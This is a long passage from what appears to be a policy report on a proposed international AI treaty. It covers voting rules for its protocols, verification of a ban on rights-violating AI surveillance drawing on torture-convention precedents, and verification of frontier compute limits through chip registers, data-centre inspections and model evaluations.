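The framework's conference should be able to adopt a new protocol by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. A government that dislikes a protocol can decline to join it, so a veto would only stop other governments from binding themselves. If all 98 supporters in Geneva had been parties to the convention and had voted for a mandate, they would have made up 77% of its 128 parties. The 66 parties that had declared themselves by August would have fallen well short of two-thirds.

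The conference should have to try for consensus at two successive meetings before it votes, because an early vote could provoke a major power into leaving the talks. Japan gave another good reason for consensus in 2024, when it told the UN that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if the countries with advanced technology took part. A protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not these neighbours. However, the frontier protocol's rule for entry into force already deals with this danger, and the rights protocol is worth having even without those states.

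Article 6 of the sample convention leaves decisions under a protocol to that protocol's parties, and the weapons convention does the same for amendments. In the earlier example with 100 states, the frontier protocol had 35 parties. If the whole framework decided on the compute limit by consensus, any one of the 65 non-parties could block an update. Under a two-thirds rule, the 65 together could still block every change, although the limit would not bind them. They might also vote for concessions at the expense of the 35. Likewise, a government that uses surveillance widely should have no say in how other countries restrict their own police.

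This separation has to cover procedure as well as votes. Each protocol needs its own meetings, agenda, rules of procedure and committees, written into its text. Otherwise a dispute over observers under one protocol could stop work under both, as in Geneva. One blocked committee could also hold up two treaties, as in the climate talks of 2013. Each protocol should also pay its own running costs, so that nobody can use a shared budget as a veto.

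The rights protocol can rely on ordinary amendments. Its bans are defined in words, so a well-drafted ban on identifying everyone in a crowd from their bodies or behaviour would cover a new method, such as gait recognition, without any change. Extending the ban to a new practice is a political choice about police powers that parliaments will want to make themselves. Some parties will keep the old text while others accept the new one, as has happened with the weapons convention's rules on mines, but this is tolerable because a rights ban can work in one state even if its neighbours have not accepted it. An amendment should therefore take effect after ten ratifications, among the states that accept it, rather than wait for three-quarters of the parties as the Doha Amendment did.

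In the frontier protocol, the compute level, the rules for counting compute, and the tests of whether people can reliably shut a system down all have to be adjustable without an amendment. If changing the counting rules required an amendment, developers could move computation into a later stage of training that the original text did not count. An adjustment would require two-thirds of the protocol's parties, including a majority of the states listed in its annex. If the United States and China are the only states listed, both must agree, so each has a veto. Neither would be likely to join on other terms, and the automatic cuts prevent either from using its veto to loosen the limit.

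| Decision | Who decides | Rule | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a new protocol | All parties to the framework | Consensus, or two-thirds after two failed attempts | When a state ratifies it and it is in force |
| Amend the rights protocol | Its parties | Consensus, or two-thirds | Only on states that ratify, after ten ratifications |
| Adjust the frontier protocol's compute level, counting rules or shutdown tests | Its parties, meeting every six months | Consensus, or two-thirds including a majority of the listed states | On all its parties, 60 days after notice |
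| Lower the compute level on schedule | Nobody | Automatic cut of two-thirds a year, unless an adjustment changes it | On all its parties, each year |
| Add a new prohibition to the frontier protocol | Its parties | Consensus, or two-thirds including a majority of the listed states | Only on states that ratify, once all the listed states have done so |

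## Verifying a ban on AI uses that violate human rights

Governments that joined the rights protocol would have to restrain their own police, welfare offices and security services, and they would also hold most of the evidence of whether they had done so. The UN Convention against Torture has the same problem, because it bans something that officials do in closed buildings and then deny. Its record gives a fair idea of which verification methods would work for AI.

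### The facts an inspector needs

An inspector who suspected a breach would have to establish four facts:

1. A system exists that can do what the protocol bans. Contracts, budgets and camera locations can show this.
2. A particular body runs it. A city may own the cameras, while a company runs the software and a security service receives the results.
3. That body uses it for a banned purpose.
4. The use affects people, for example by recording their movements or costing them a benefit.

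A system's purpose is usually the hardest thing to prove, because the same cameras and face-matching software can find a missing child or record where everybody goes. The two uses differ in whose faces the software searches for, how long it keeps data on everyone else, and what officers do with the results. Outsiders rarely see the settings and logs that would show this, and staff can change the settings in minutes.

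The wording of a ban can make violations even harder to prove. A Council of Europe (2022) draft of the AI convention had an article on prohibited AI practices. In comments compiled by the Council of Europe (2022), Malta objected that such rules would restrict only the use of AI in an activity such as social scoring, not the activity itself. Under a rule like that, a welfare office could claim that its clerks calculate the scores by hand. The rights protocol should therefore ban social scoring by public authorities whatever method they use.

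Companies hold most of the evidence needed to verify the ban on manipulation, and the harm happens in private conversations. Researchers can pose as lonely teenagers and record how a chatbot responds, but they would need the company's internal tests and messages to show that the company knew how the chatbot affected users.

Other governments are unlikely to detect many violations. States spend heavily on satellites and spies to find a rival's secret weapons because those weapons threaten them. A government that tracks its own residents threatens its neighbours much less. The first evidence would mostly come from people inside the country, whom the government can easily punish.

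### Reports and complaints

The torture convention's basic tool is the periodic report. Every four years, each party must describe what it has done to prevent torture, and a committee of ten independent experts questions its officials in Geneva. On 1 May 2026 the convention had 176 parties, of which 25 were late with their first report and 40 with a later one, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session after Adopting Concluding Observations* (2026). The committee had reviewed eight states in the previous year, and another 52 reports were awaiting review. At that rate it would need six and a half years to clear the backlog, and 22 years to review every party once. The rate was unusually low because the committee had lost five weeks of meetings to the UN's cash shortage.

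Reports are still useful because a government that describes its practices in writing gives others claims to dispute, and the committee meets non-governmental organisations before it questions each state. But a government that tortures people or tracks a whole city is very unlikely to report it.

Individuals can also complain to the committee about a state that has accepted this procedure, but only 71 of the 176 parties have. Since 1989 the committee has registered 1,335 complaints and ruled on the substance of 541, finding a violation in 230, or 43%. Most complaints come from people fighting deportation to a country where they fear torture, so the accused state is often the one they fled to. According to UN Geneva, some states have failed to carry out the committee's decisions.

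Complaints would work for detecting social scoring, because someone who loses a benefit notices, but they would work badly for secret tracking, because the people affected don't know about it.

People who speak up need protection. Four Burundian lawyers took part in the committee's review of their country in 2016. Soon after, the public prosecutor asked for them to be disbarred, and a court eventually agreed. The committee found that Burundi had broken its duty not to punish people for cooperating, and called on it to restore the lawyers' licences (UN Geneva, 2026). Burundi refused to take part in the complaint procedure.

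### Evidence from journalists, researchers and courts

The most detailed evidence about surveillance has come from outside treaty bodies. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China. Researchers reverse-engineered the app and found that it sent officers instructions to investigate people for such things as using too much electricity. The code showed the system's purpose, which is usually the hardest fact to establish.

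Mistakes can also expose a system. Digital Watch's news digest *US Department of Justice reveals facial recognition policy details* describes facial-recognition cameras that the Israeli military placed at checkpoints on roads Palestinians were using to flee south in Gaza. The system wrongly flagged the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained and interrogated. The case gave reporters a named person and a specific error. A treaty with a defence exemption like the Council of Europe's might not cover this use.

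A court can rule that a state violated human rights even without direct proof that it used facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a week later. He suspected facial recognition but couldn't prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record when they used it. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had found him so fast, and the government did not clearly deny it. The court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

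This reasoning is useful for a treaty on AI because, if a government keeps no records, a court or committee can hold the gap against the government instead of the victim. But the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022, and the ruling did little for passengers in Moscow. Evidence from Xinjiang has led to even less action. In October 2022, weeks after the UN's human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity there, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

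### Unannounced visits

The torture convention bans torture absolutely, even in war or an emergency. Its Optional Protocol of 2002 lets inspectors check places of detention. The protocol took effect in June 2006 and had 96 parties twenty years later, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *OPCAT 20th Anniversary Joint Statement* (2026). That is just over half of the convention's 176, so about 80 governments have accepted the ban without the inspections. The sample convention should instead require any state that joins the rights protocol to accept its inspections, even if fewer states join as a result.

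A Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, with 25 independent experts, carries out the international visits. Under the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002), they may:

- go to any place where the authorities hold people, or may be holding them, and choose the places themselves
- see all information about the number of detainees, their treatment and their conditions
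- interview detainees and anyone else in private
- bring outside experts, though the state can object to a particular expert, in which case the subcommittee proposes another.

A government can object to a visit to a particular place only for pressing reasons of natural disaster, serious disorder on the site, public safety or national defence that temporarily prevent the visit. A declared state of emergency is not enough. Officials may not punish anybody for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false". Without that phrase, a government could call a witness a liar and prosecute them.

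Governments know in advance that an inspection team is coming to the country, but not which buildings it will enter. This works for prisons because a warden can't hide an overcrowded wing in an hour. But an operator could switch off a tracking system while the inspectors were still at the front desk, so inspectors of AI systems would need records of past use that the operator can't secretly alter.

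The subcommittee's role is also less investigative than its powers suggest. Andreea Lachsz, in the University of Technology Sydney's *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit* (2022), explains that it gives governments confidential advice on preventing abuse, and does not judge complaints or try to shame governments. By the end of 2025 it had sent states 95 reports, of which 58 were public, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). Confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to open their prisons, but it also keeps more than a third of the reports from the public.

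Visits are also rare. The subcommittee planned eight for 2025 but could afford only four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique. On those trips, its members saw more than 100 places of detention and interviewed more than 900 people. At four visits a year, it would take 24 years to visit all 96 parties.

### Refused visits

Most governments let the inspectors in. By early 2023 they had made over 80 visits, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia’s credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit*. They had suspended four because of obstruction, and Nicaragua had refused them a second visit.

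| Country | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | Officials kept inspectors out of several places in September 2014 | The visit resumed in April 2015, with a confidential report |
| Ukraine | The security service refused entry in May 2016 | The visit resumed in September 2016, with a public report |
| Rwanda | Inspectors met obstruction in October 2017 | The subcommittee ended the visit in June 2018 without a report |
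| Australia | New South Wales and Queensland barred inspectors from some sites in October 2022 | The subcommittee ended the visit in February 2023 |
| Nicaragua | The government refused a second visit | The UN published its report on the first one in November 2022 |

The closest parallel to inspecting a security service's surveillance system comes from Ukraine, where the security service refused to admit UN torture prevention inspectors. The head of the service said that its sites held no detainees, so there was nothing to inspect. Another official said the service had objected to a Russian on the team, according to Human Rights House. After the inspectors made the refusal public, they got into the sites within four months, as UN Human Rights' *UN torture prevention body concludes Ukraine visit* (2016) reported. Publicity can therefore work even against a security service in wartime. But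 in four months, a tracking system that deletes its data after 30 days could have erased the evidence.

Australia's refusal came from two of its states, and the national government did not overcome it. City and regional police run many camera systems, so the rights protocol must also make each party responsible for its local authorities' compliance.

The protocol's only penalty for refusal is publicity, which is unlikely to deter a government that already ignores criticism. At the subcommittee's request, the Committee against Torture may make a public statement or publish a confidential report. The two bodies used this power jointly for the first time against Nicaragua, according to Scoop's *Nicaragua* (2022). ISHR's *Persons deprived of their liberty* notes that the published report covered a visit in May 2014, so the findings had stayed secret for eight years. Nicaragua had also refused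 reviews by six UN committees in the previous year.

### National inspection bodies

Each party to the torture protocol must also set up its own independent inspection body within a year of joining, with much the same access as the UN subcommittee. These national inspectors can return every month, speak the language and don't have to travel from abroad. The subcommittee's chair, María Luisa Romero, said in a statement carried by the news agency UNB that the national bodies keep visiting when the subcommittee cannot.

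The national body's weakness is that the government it inspects creates and funds it. In April 2025, 12 parties were not complying with the duty to set one up, according to UN Geneva (2025). The protocol also lets a state postpone the duty for three years on joining, which can be extended by two more. The rights protocol should require a state to have a working national body before it can join.

Outsiders can inspect secret services, although a government may say otherwise. The Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom each have an independent body whose staff hold security clearance, read the services' files and publish what they can. The rights protocol could require every party to have a similar body.

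### Whether the Council of Europe's convention could detect a breach

The Council of Europe's AI convention has no inspectors. Its text, which Rotenberg reproduces, requires each party to report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and "periodically" afterwards. The conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no express power to investigate a party or hear complaints from individuals. Each party must also give one or more independent national bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.

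The reports are unlikely to reveal a breach. Each party judges its own risks and measures, as the explanatory report on datenrecht.ch confirms, so a government could truthfully report that its surveillance needed no changes. The conference could question that claim at a hearing but could not check it.

The national bodies have a better chance of verifying a ban, at least with ordinary police. The convention also requires parties to document AI systems that can significantly affect human rights, and to give the people affected enough information to contest a decision. But a party need not apply the convention to national security, so it could exempt its security service from the national body's oversight. For the 46 members of the Council of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for Glukhin, remains a stronger check. Canada, Japan and other non-members that signed the convention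 are outside the court's jurisdiction.

### What the Munich draft adds

The draft Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights came out of a meeting of experts in July 2024. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024), over 50 experts contributed, and the organisers hoped to take the draft to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025. It has no legal force, and the 2026 edition of its white paper, Globethics' *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026), still describes it as a proposal.

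*Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan 2025, first edition of the white paper) recommends that states guarantee people's ability to understand an algorithm's decisions about them, contest unjust ones and opt out of AI systems. It also recommends that states consider a right to be told of such decisions. These rights would help verification because many people could obtain evidence without an inspector. For example, a resident who asks why she lost her housing benefit and receives a "reliability score" has documented social scoring.

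The white paper also calls for a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would monitor and investigate harm from AI. The UN already has such experts on torture, privacy and other subjects. They can write to any government, even one that has joined no treaty, but they need its consent to visit. A rapporteur would therefore be most useful for countries outside the rights protocol, where the protocol's inspectors could not go.

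Secret tracking is harder to verify, since no police force will warn a suspect during an investigation. German law partly solves this problem for wiretaps by requiring the authorities to notify people afterwards, once this no longer endangers the investigation. The rights protocol can apply the same rule to biometric searches.

### A case of citywide tracking

Suppose a party to the rights protocol has 20,000 cameras in its capital. The protocol's national-security exemption lets a security service use biometric searches to find a named person, with a judge's approval, for up to 60 days at a time. The exemption does not excuse anyone from inspection.

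A technician at a contractor gives a newspaper the system's training manual. In it, an officer enters a photograph of a person and gets a map of everywhere that person has been in the past month. The manual and the contract show that the system exists and who runs it, but not how officers use it. Then an activist on trial for an unauthorised protest finds in her file a list of the metro stations she had used that week. No judge had approved a search for her. She complains to the national inspection body.

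The national body's inspectors arrive at the police control room without warning. The police show them the cameras but say that the face matching happens at the security service. The service claims the exemption and refuses to let the inspectors in. Under the protocol, it must then preserve its data and logs immediately and admit inspectors within 14 days. The national body also calls in two international inspectors with security clearance.

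The service now gives its defence. The cameras store ordinary video, it says, and the software searches faces only after a judge approves. Inspectors can test this without learning about every investigation. They draw a random sample from the log of searches and ask for the judge's order behind each one. If a share *s* of all searches had no order, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

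1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If 1% of searches had no order, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Say the inspectors find 41 without an order, including the search for the activist. Then probably between 10% and 18% of all searches had no order, far too many to be explained by a few clerical errors.

The test depends on a complete log. Inspectors would run a few searches of their own and check that the log recorded them, then compare the number of logged searches with the contractor's invoices and server backups. They would also have to check whether the software analyses faces continuously. If it does, and stores everyone's movements, the system is indiscriminate even if a judge approved every search.

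A live watch list is less clear-cut, because the software scans every face in a square but immediately discards those that match nobody on the list. Amnesty International (2024) wanted the Council of Europe to ban public facial recognition altogether, whereas many police forces regard watch lists as targeted. The protocol's text has to settle whether the ban covers live watch lists, or inspectors will have to make that political decision case by case.

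The protocol's committee sends its draft findings to the government, allows 60 days for a reply and then publishes both. It calls on the government to stop the unapproved searches, notify the people they targeted, pay compensation and delete the data. Deletion has to come last, because victims may need the data in court. Only the country's own courts and parliament can enforce any of this. The inspectors return within six months to see what has changed.

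If the security service never grants access, the committee can reason as the European Court did about Moscow. The manual, the activist's file and the refusal together would justify a finding of breach. The finding would not stop the tracking, but it would come within months, whereas Nicaragua's report took eight years.

### The verification clause

The rights protocol now gains these provisions:

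- **Register and logs.** Each party publishes a list of the systems its authorities use to identify or score people, with the operator and purpose of each. Security services may use a confidential list that inspectors can read. Operators keep protected logs of searches and changes to settings for two years.
- **Reports and complaints.** Parties report every four years, and the committee reviews a party without its report if that is late. Every party accepts individual complaints on joining. Organisations may complain for people who cannot know that a system has tracked them.
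- **National inspectors.** An independent body, with its own budget and with access to police, local authorities and security services, must be working before a state can join. It can also inspect companies' records and tests for the ban on manipulation.
- **International visits.** Inspectors visit each party at least every four years and choose sites without notice. A party may delay entry to a site for 14 days at most, and only for physical danger. It must preserve all data from the moment of the request.
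- **National security.** The exemption covers only approved searches for named people. The authorities notify those people afterwards, once this no longer endangers the investigation.
- **Witnesses and refusals.** No party may punish anyone for giving information. If a party refuses access, the committee may draw conclusions from the refusal and must publish its findings within 60 days.

In the earlier example with 100 states, visiting each of the 65 parties every four years would mean about 16 visits a year, twice as many as the torture inspectors planned to make in 2025. The parties would have to fund these visits themselves, because the UN's budget has already fallen short for the torture committee.

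Even a well-funded clause would miss many abuses. It would work best in countries with a free press and independent courts, where a technician can leak a manual and an activist can read her own file. Elsewhere, a secret system could run for years if nobody outside the security service knew of it and the service left it off the confidential list. A government could also buy the results from a company abroad, or track people through their phones, which falls outside the ban because it is not biometric. Checks on large data centres, which the frontier protocol will need, would not help much, because face matching can run on ordinary servers. Inspectors would see very little of a chatbot's private conversations with children unless a parent, a researcher or an employee brought them evidence.

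## Verifying limits on dangerous frontier AI development

A training run above the frontier protocol's limit is harder to hide than a police force's secret searches, because it needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols also limit measurable quantities, and both leave most of the measuring to governments.

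### CFC reports and the evidence in the air

Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports every year how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported. The protocol has no inspectors. If the figures show a breach, or a government admits it can't comply, a committee of ten parties works out a plan with that government. The parties can offer technical and financial help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the protocol, and they nearly always choose help. In 1995 Russia announced it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties backed foreign aid on condition that Russia supplied better data and restricted its exports. Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000.

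This approach suits governments that admit a problem, but it missed a large breach that no government had reported. The breach involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and the protocol has banned nearly all production worldwide since 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that new production was the most likely cause. Their data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

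In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because many regions have no monitoring station near enough. China promised a crackdown, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. This brought them to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the fall.

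Scientists took more than five years to report the breach of the Montreal Protocol, but they did not need China's permission to detect it, because the gas spreads from the factory around the world. A training run leaves no such trace, so an outside observer might see a building's heat and power lines but not what its computers are calculating. In a talk published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, the AI governance researcher Aaron Scher cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an AI treaty but warns against concluding that such a treaty would be routine.

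### Kyoto's inventories and its 1.3 multiplier

Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries submitted yearly inventories of their emissions. Governments calculate most of these figures instead of measuring them, for example by multiplying the amount of coal a country burns by the coal's carbon content. Teams of foreign experts reviewed each inventory and could replace a missing or doubtful number with a deliberately cautious one. Unresolved problems went to a compliance committee, which had an advisory branch and an enforcement branch. In April 2008 the enforcement branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because of flaws in its system for compiling the inventory. It readmitted Greece that November, after the government fixed the flaws.

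A country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. If it could emit 500 million tonnes and emitted 520 million, it would lose 26 million. The enforcement branch never applied this penalty. It would have had little effect on a government that refused a limit for the next period, as Japan and Russia did.

The inventory method would work well for AI. A data centre's operator can calculate how much compute it used from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and reviewers can count any hours the operator can't explain as training. Kyoto's penalty, a smaller allowance the next year, would not work because the model trained above the limit would still exist. Inspectors have to stop the training run before it ends or secure the resulting model.

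### Inspectors at the factory gate

The original weapons convention had no verification. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are more useful precedents, because rivals who distrusted each other agreed to inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities.

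The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the treaty until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' secrets. Biology is also harder to inspect because, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The article places large clusters of AI chips between the easy and the hard cases. A cluster is as physical as a missile factory, but a company can switch the same machines from serving customers to training a prohibited model within a day.

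A sceptical paper from the Hoover Institution argues that this makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. The difference is real, but it affects counting chips, which is much like counting missiles, less than it affects finding out what the chips have calculated.

### Counting the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty with a plan for verifying a compute limit. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans, so their limits are strict. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,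 Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that is closer to the frontier protocol. Above a compute threshold, a developer could continue only under strict oversight by an international network of government AI safety institutes, which could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable.

Verifying these limits requires knowing where the chips are. This is easier because few companies control the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three firms dominate production of the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Governments would register existing clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before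 moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and a similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

Verification is weakest for chips already sold. Suppose manufacturers' records show 10 million chips and owners declare 9.9 million. The missing 100,000 chips are only 1% of the total, but they could train several large models at once. Smuggling makes gaps of this size plausible. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

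The number of chips that matters depends on the limit. For a run of *t* seconds on chips that each perform *s* useful operations a second, a developer needs

chips = limit / (*s* × *t*)

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is the rate Scher and colleagues assume. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The table's last column applies their judgement of how hard it would be to find a data centre of each size.

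| Training limit | Where this level appears | H100s for a 100-day run | Finding an undeclared site of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked | About 12,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | About 1,200 | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues' ban | About 120 | Difficult |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues' limit on further training of older models | About 12 | Very difficult |

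A strict compute limit is harder to enforce than a loose one because a developer needs fewer chips to exceed it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with thresholds as low as 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 would reach in 12 days. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer.

This is a problem for the sample convention's automatic cuts. If the limit starts at 10²⁶ and falls by two-thirds a year, a 100-day run at the limit takes 12,000 chips at first, about 1,300 after two years and about 50 after five. Newer chips would reduce these numbers further. By Scher and colleagues' judgement, inspectors could have trouble finding secret sites after about two years of cuts, well before the limit reaches a level that universities can afford. The parties will have to weigh this when deciding how long the cuts should continue.

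### Inspecting the data centres

A cluster of 12,000 H100s would need only about 18 megawatts, less than 2% of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. Satellite images, electricity records and purchases of cooling equipment can help inspectors find such a site, but many ordinary data centres look similar. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that developers' own reports don't replace outside checks. The same applies to governments' lists of data centres.

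At declared sites, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, seal equipment and install cameras. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Annual visits would not be enough, because builders have finished a frontier data centre in as little as four months (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The most important sites need resident inspectors, like the two that the US nuclear regulator keeps at every commercial power plant. If 200 sites were big enough for a prohibited run, putting four inspectors at each would take 800 people, about eight times as many as AMC Insights counts at the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

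Undeclared sites are harder to verify than declared ones. A government that shows inspectors a data centre still can't prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) lists this difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for AI agreements. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at short notice. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

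Their draft has a serious flaw. A council that initially consists of the United States and China must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no government requested one in that convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would have been embarrassing. Frequent random visits would make an inspection seem less like an accusation.

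Military data centres are the obvious place to hide a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. This may be the only way to get the two powers to agree, but verification would then be weakest at the sites where a government has the most reason to cheat.

### Confirming what a training run did

Suppose a declared site has 20,000 H100s. At the same speed as before, they can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The operator says the chips spent 30% of that time training a model, using about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rest answering customers' questions. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, that training run would be legal, but it would have broken the limit if the chips had actually trained the same model for all 100 days. Inspectors therefore have to check the customer work as well as the training.

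Network traffic could help verifiers tell training from ordinary use. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering a question takes only a small group of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting some clusters with slow cables, so that they can run existing models but not train big new ones. Reinforcement learning has made the distinction less clear, because a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. The protocol's counting rules have to include those attempts.

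Inspectors can check the declared run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between saves. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, run the same steps on computers they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result. This takes relatively little computing power because they repeat only a small sample. But they need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The sample also can't reveal a second run that the developer never declared, so inspectors have to account for the site's remaining chip time as well.

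Inspectors inside AI companies could do much of the verification without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code, experiment logs and records of compute use. Companies already collect most of this information for themselves. The article responds to concerns about trade secrets by arguing that rival states can steal them anyway.

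That answer is too quick, because a government may accept that spies obtain some secrets and still refuse to hand over all of them, and inspectors who can read a company's security logs would learn how to break in. But the article is right that waiting for perfect privacy technology could take years. It reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop such tools, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

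### Giving evaluators access to models

Compute is only a proxy for danger, so evaluators also need to test what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe. They use compute instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for this.

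Scholefield and colleagues would combine tests of models with audits of a company's security and management. They acknowledge that the tests are immature. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result, and no list of tests covers every way a model could cause harm. The British government's AI institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A failed safety test can still justify stopping a training run, but passing should not be enough on its own for the run to continue.

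Auditors' access matters as much as their tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as outside verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and includes systems that a company uses only internally. Covering those systems is essential for the frontier protocol, because a developer could otherwise avoid the rules on deployment by never releasing its model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, a November article on the legal site Just Security, also hold that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. They include deployment in the process to be checked, and a chip register alone cannot check it.

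China is less ready than the United States for joint evaluations of frontier AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, responsibility for AI in China is split among many ministries and agencies, none of which has clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. China would have to give one body that authority before joint evaluations could work.

### Methods that work today

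*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity. Those that depend on human inspectors are closest to use.

| Method | What it can establish | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many new chips exist and who bought them | Cooperation from chip makers, including China's |
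| Satellite images and power data | Where large sites are | Nothing new for very large sites, but small ones are easy to miss |
| Resident inspectors with access to logs | What a declared developer is doing | Permission that the United States and China have not given |
| Network and power monitors | Whether chips are training or serving customers | Testing against a government that tries to fool them |
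| Repeating parts of a run | Whether a declared run was honest | Access to code and data, and computers both sides trust |
| Controls built into chips | What chips are doing, without a visit | New or modified hardware |
| Tests of models | Some of a model's dangerous abilities | Better tests and full access |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, and they know of little progress since. They think adding controls to existing chips might then take another one or two years. Developers of simpler tools also need to know what to build. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a group that makes verification tools, asks companies and governments to say which claims they most need to check, because some tools can verify only one claim.

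### What a compute limit misses

Models could become dangerous even if inspectors verified that every training run stayed under the compute limit. The automatic cuts to the limit are meant to offset gradual gains in efficiency, but Finke points to better training data as another source of improvement. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

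A limit on new training runs also misses some ways of improving existing models. Anyone can download an openly released model and train it further, and even without training, a developer can get better results by giving a model more time on each question. The limit also would not stop a future method of building AI that needs far fewer chips.

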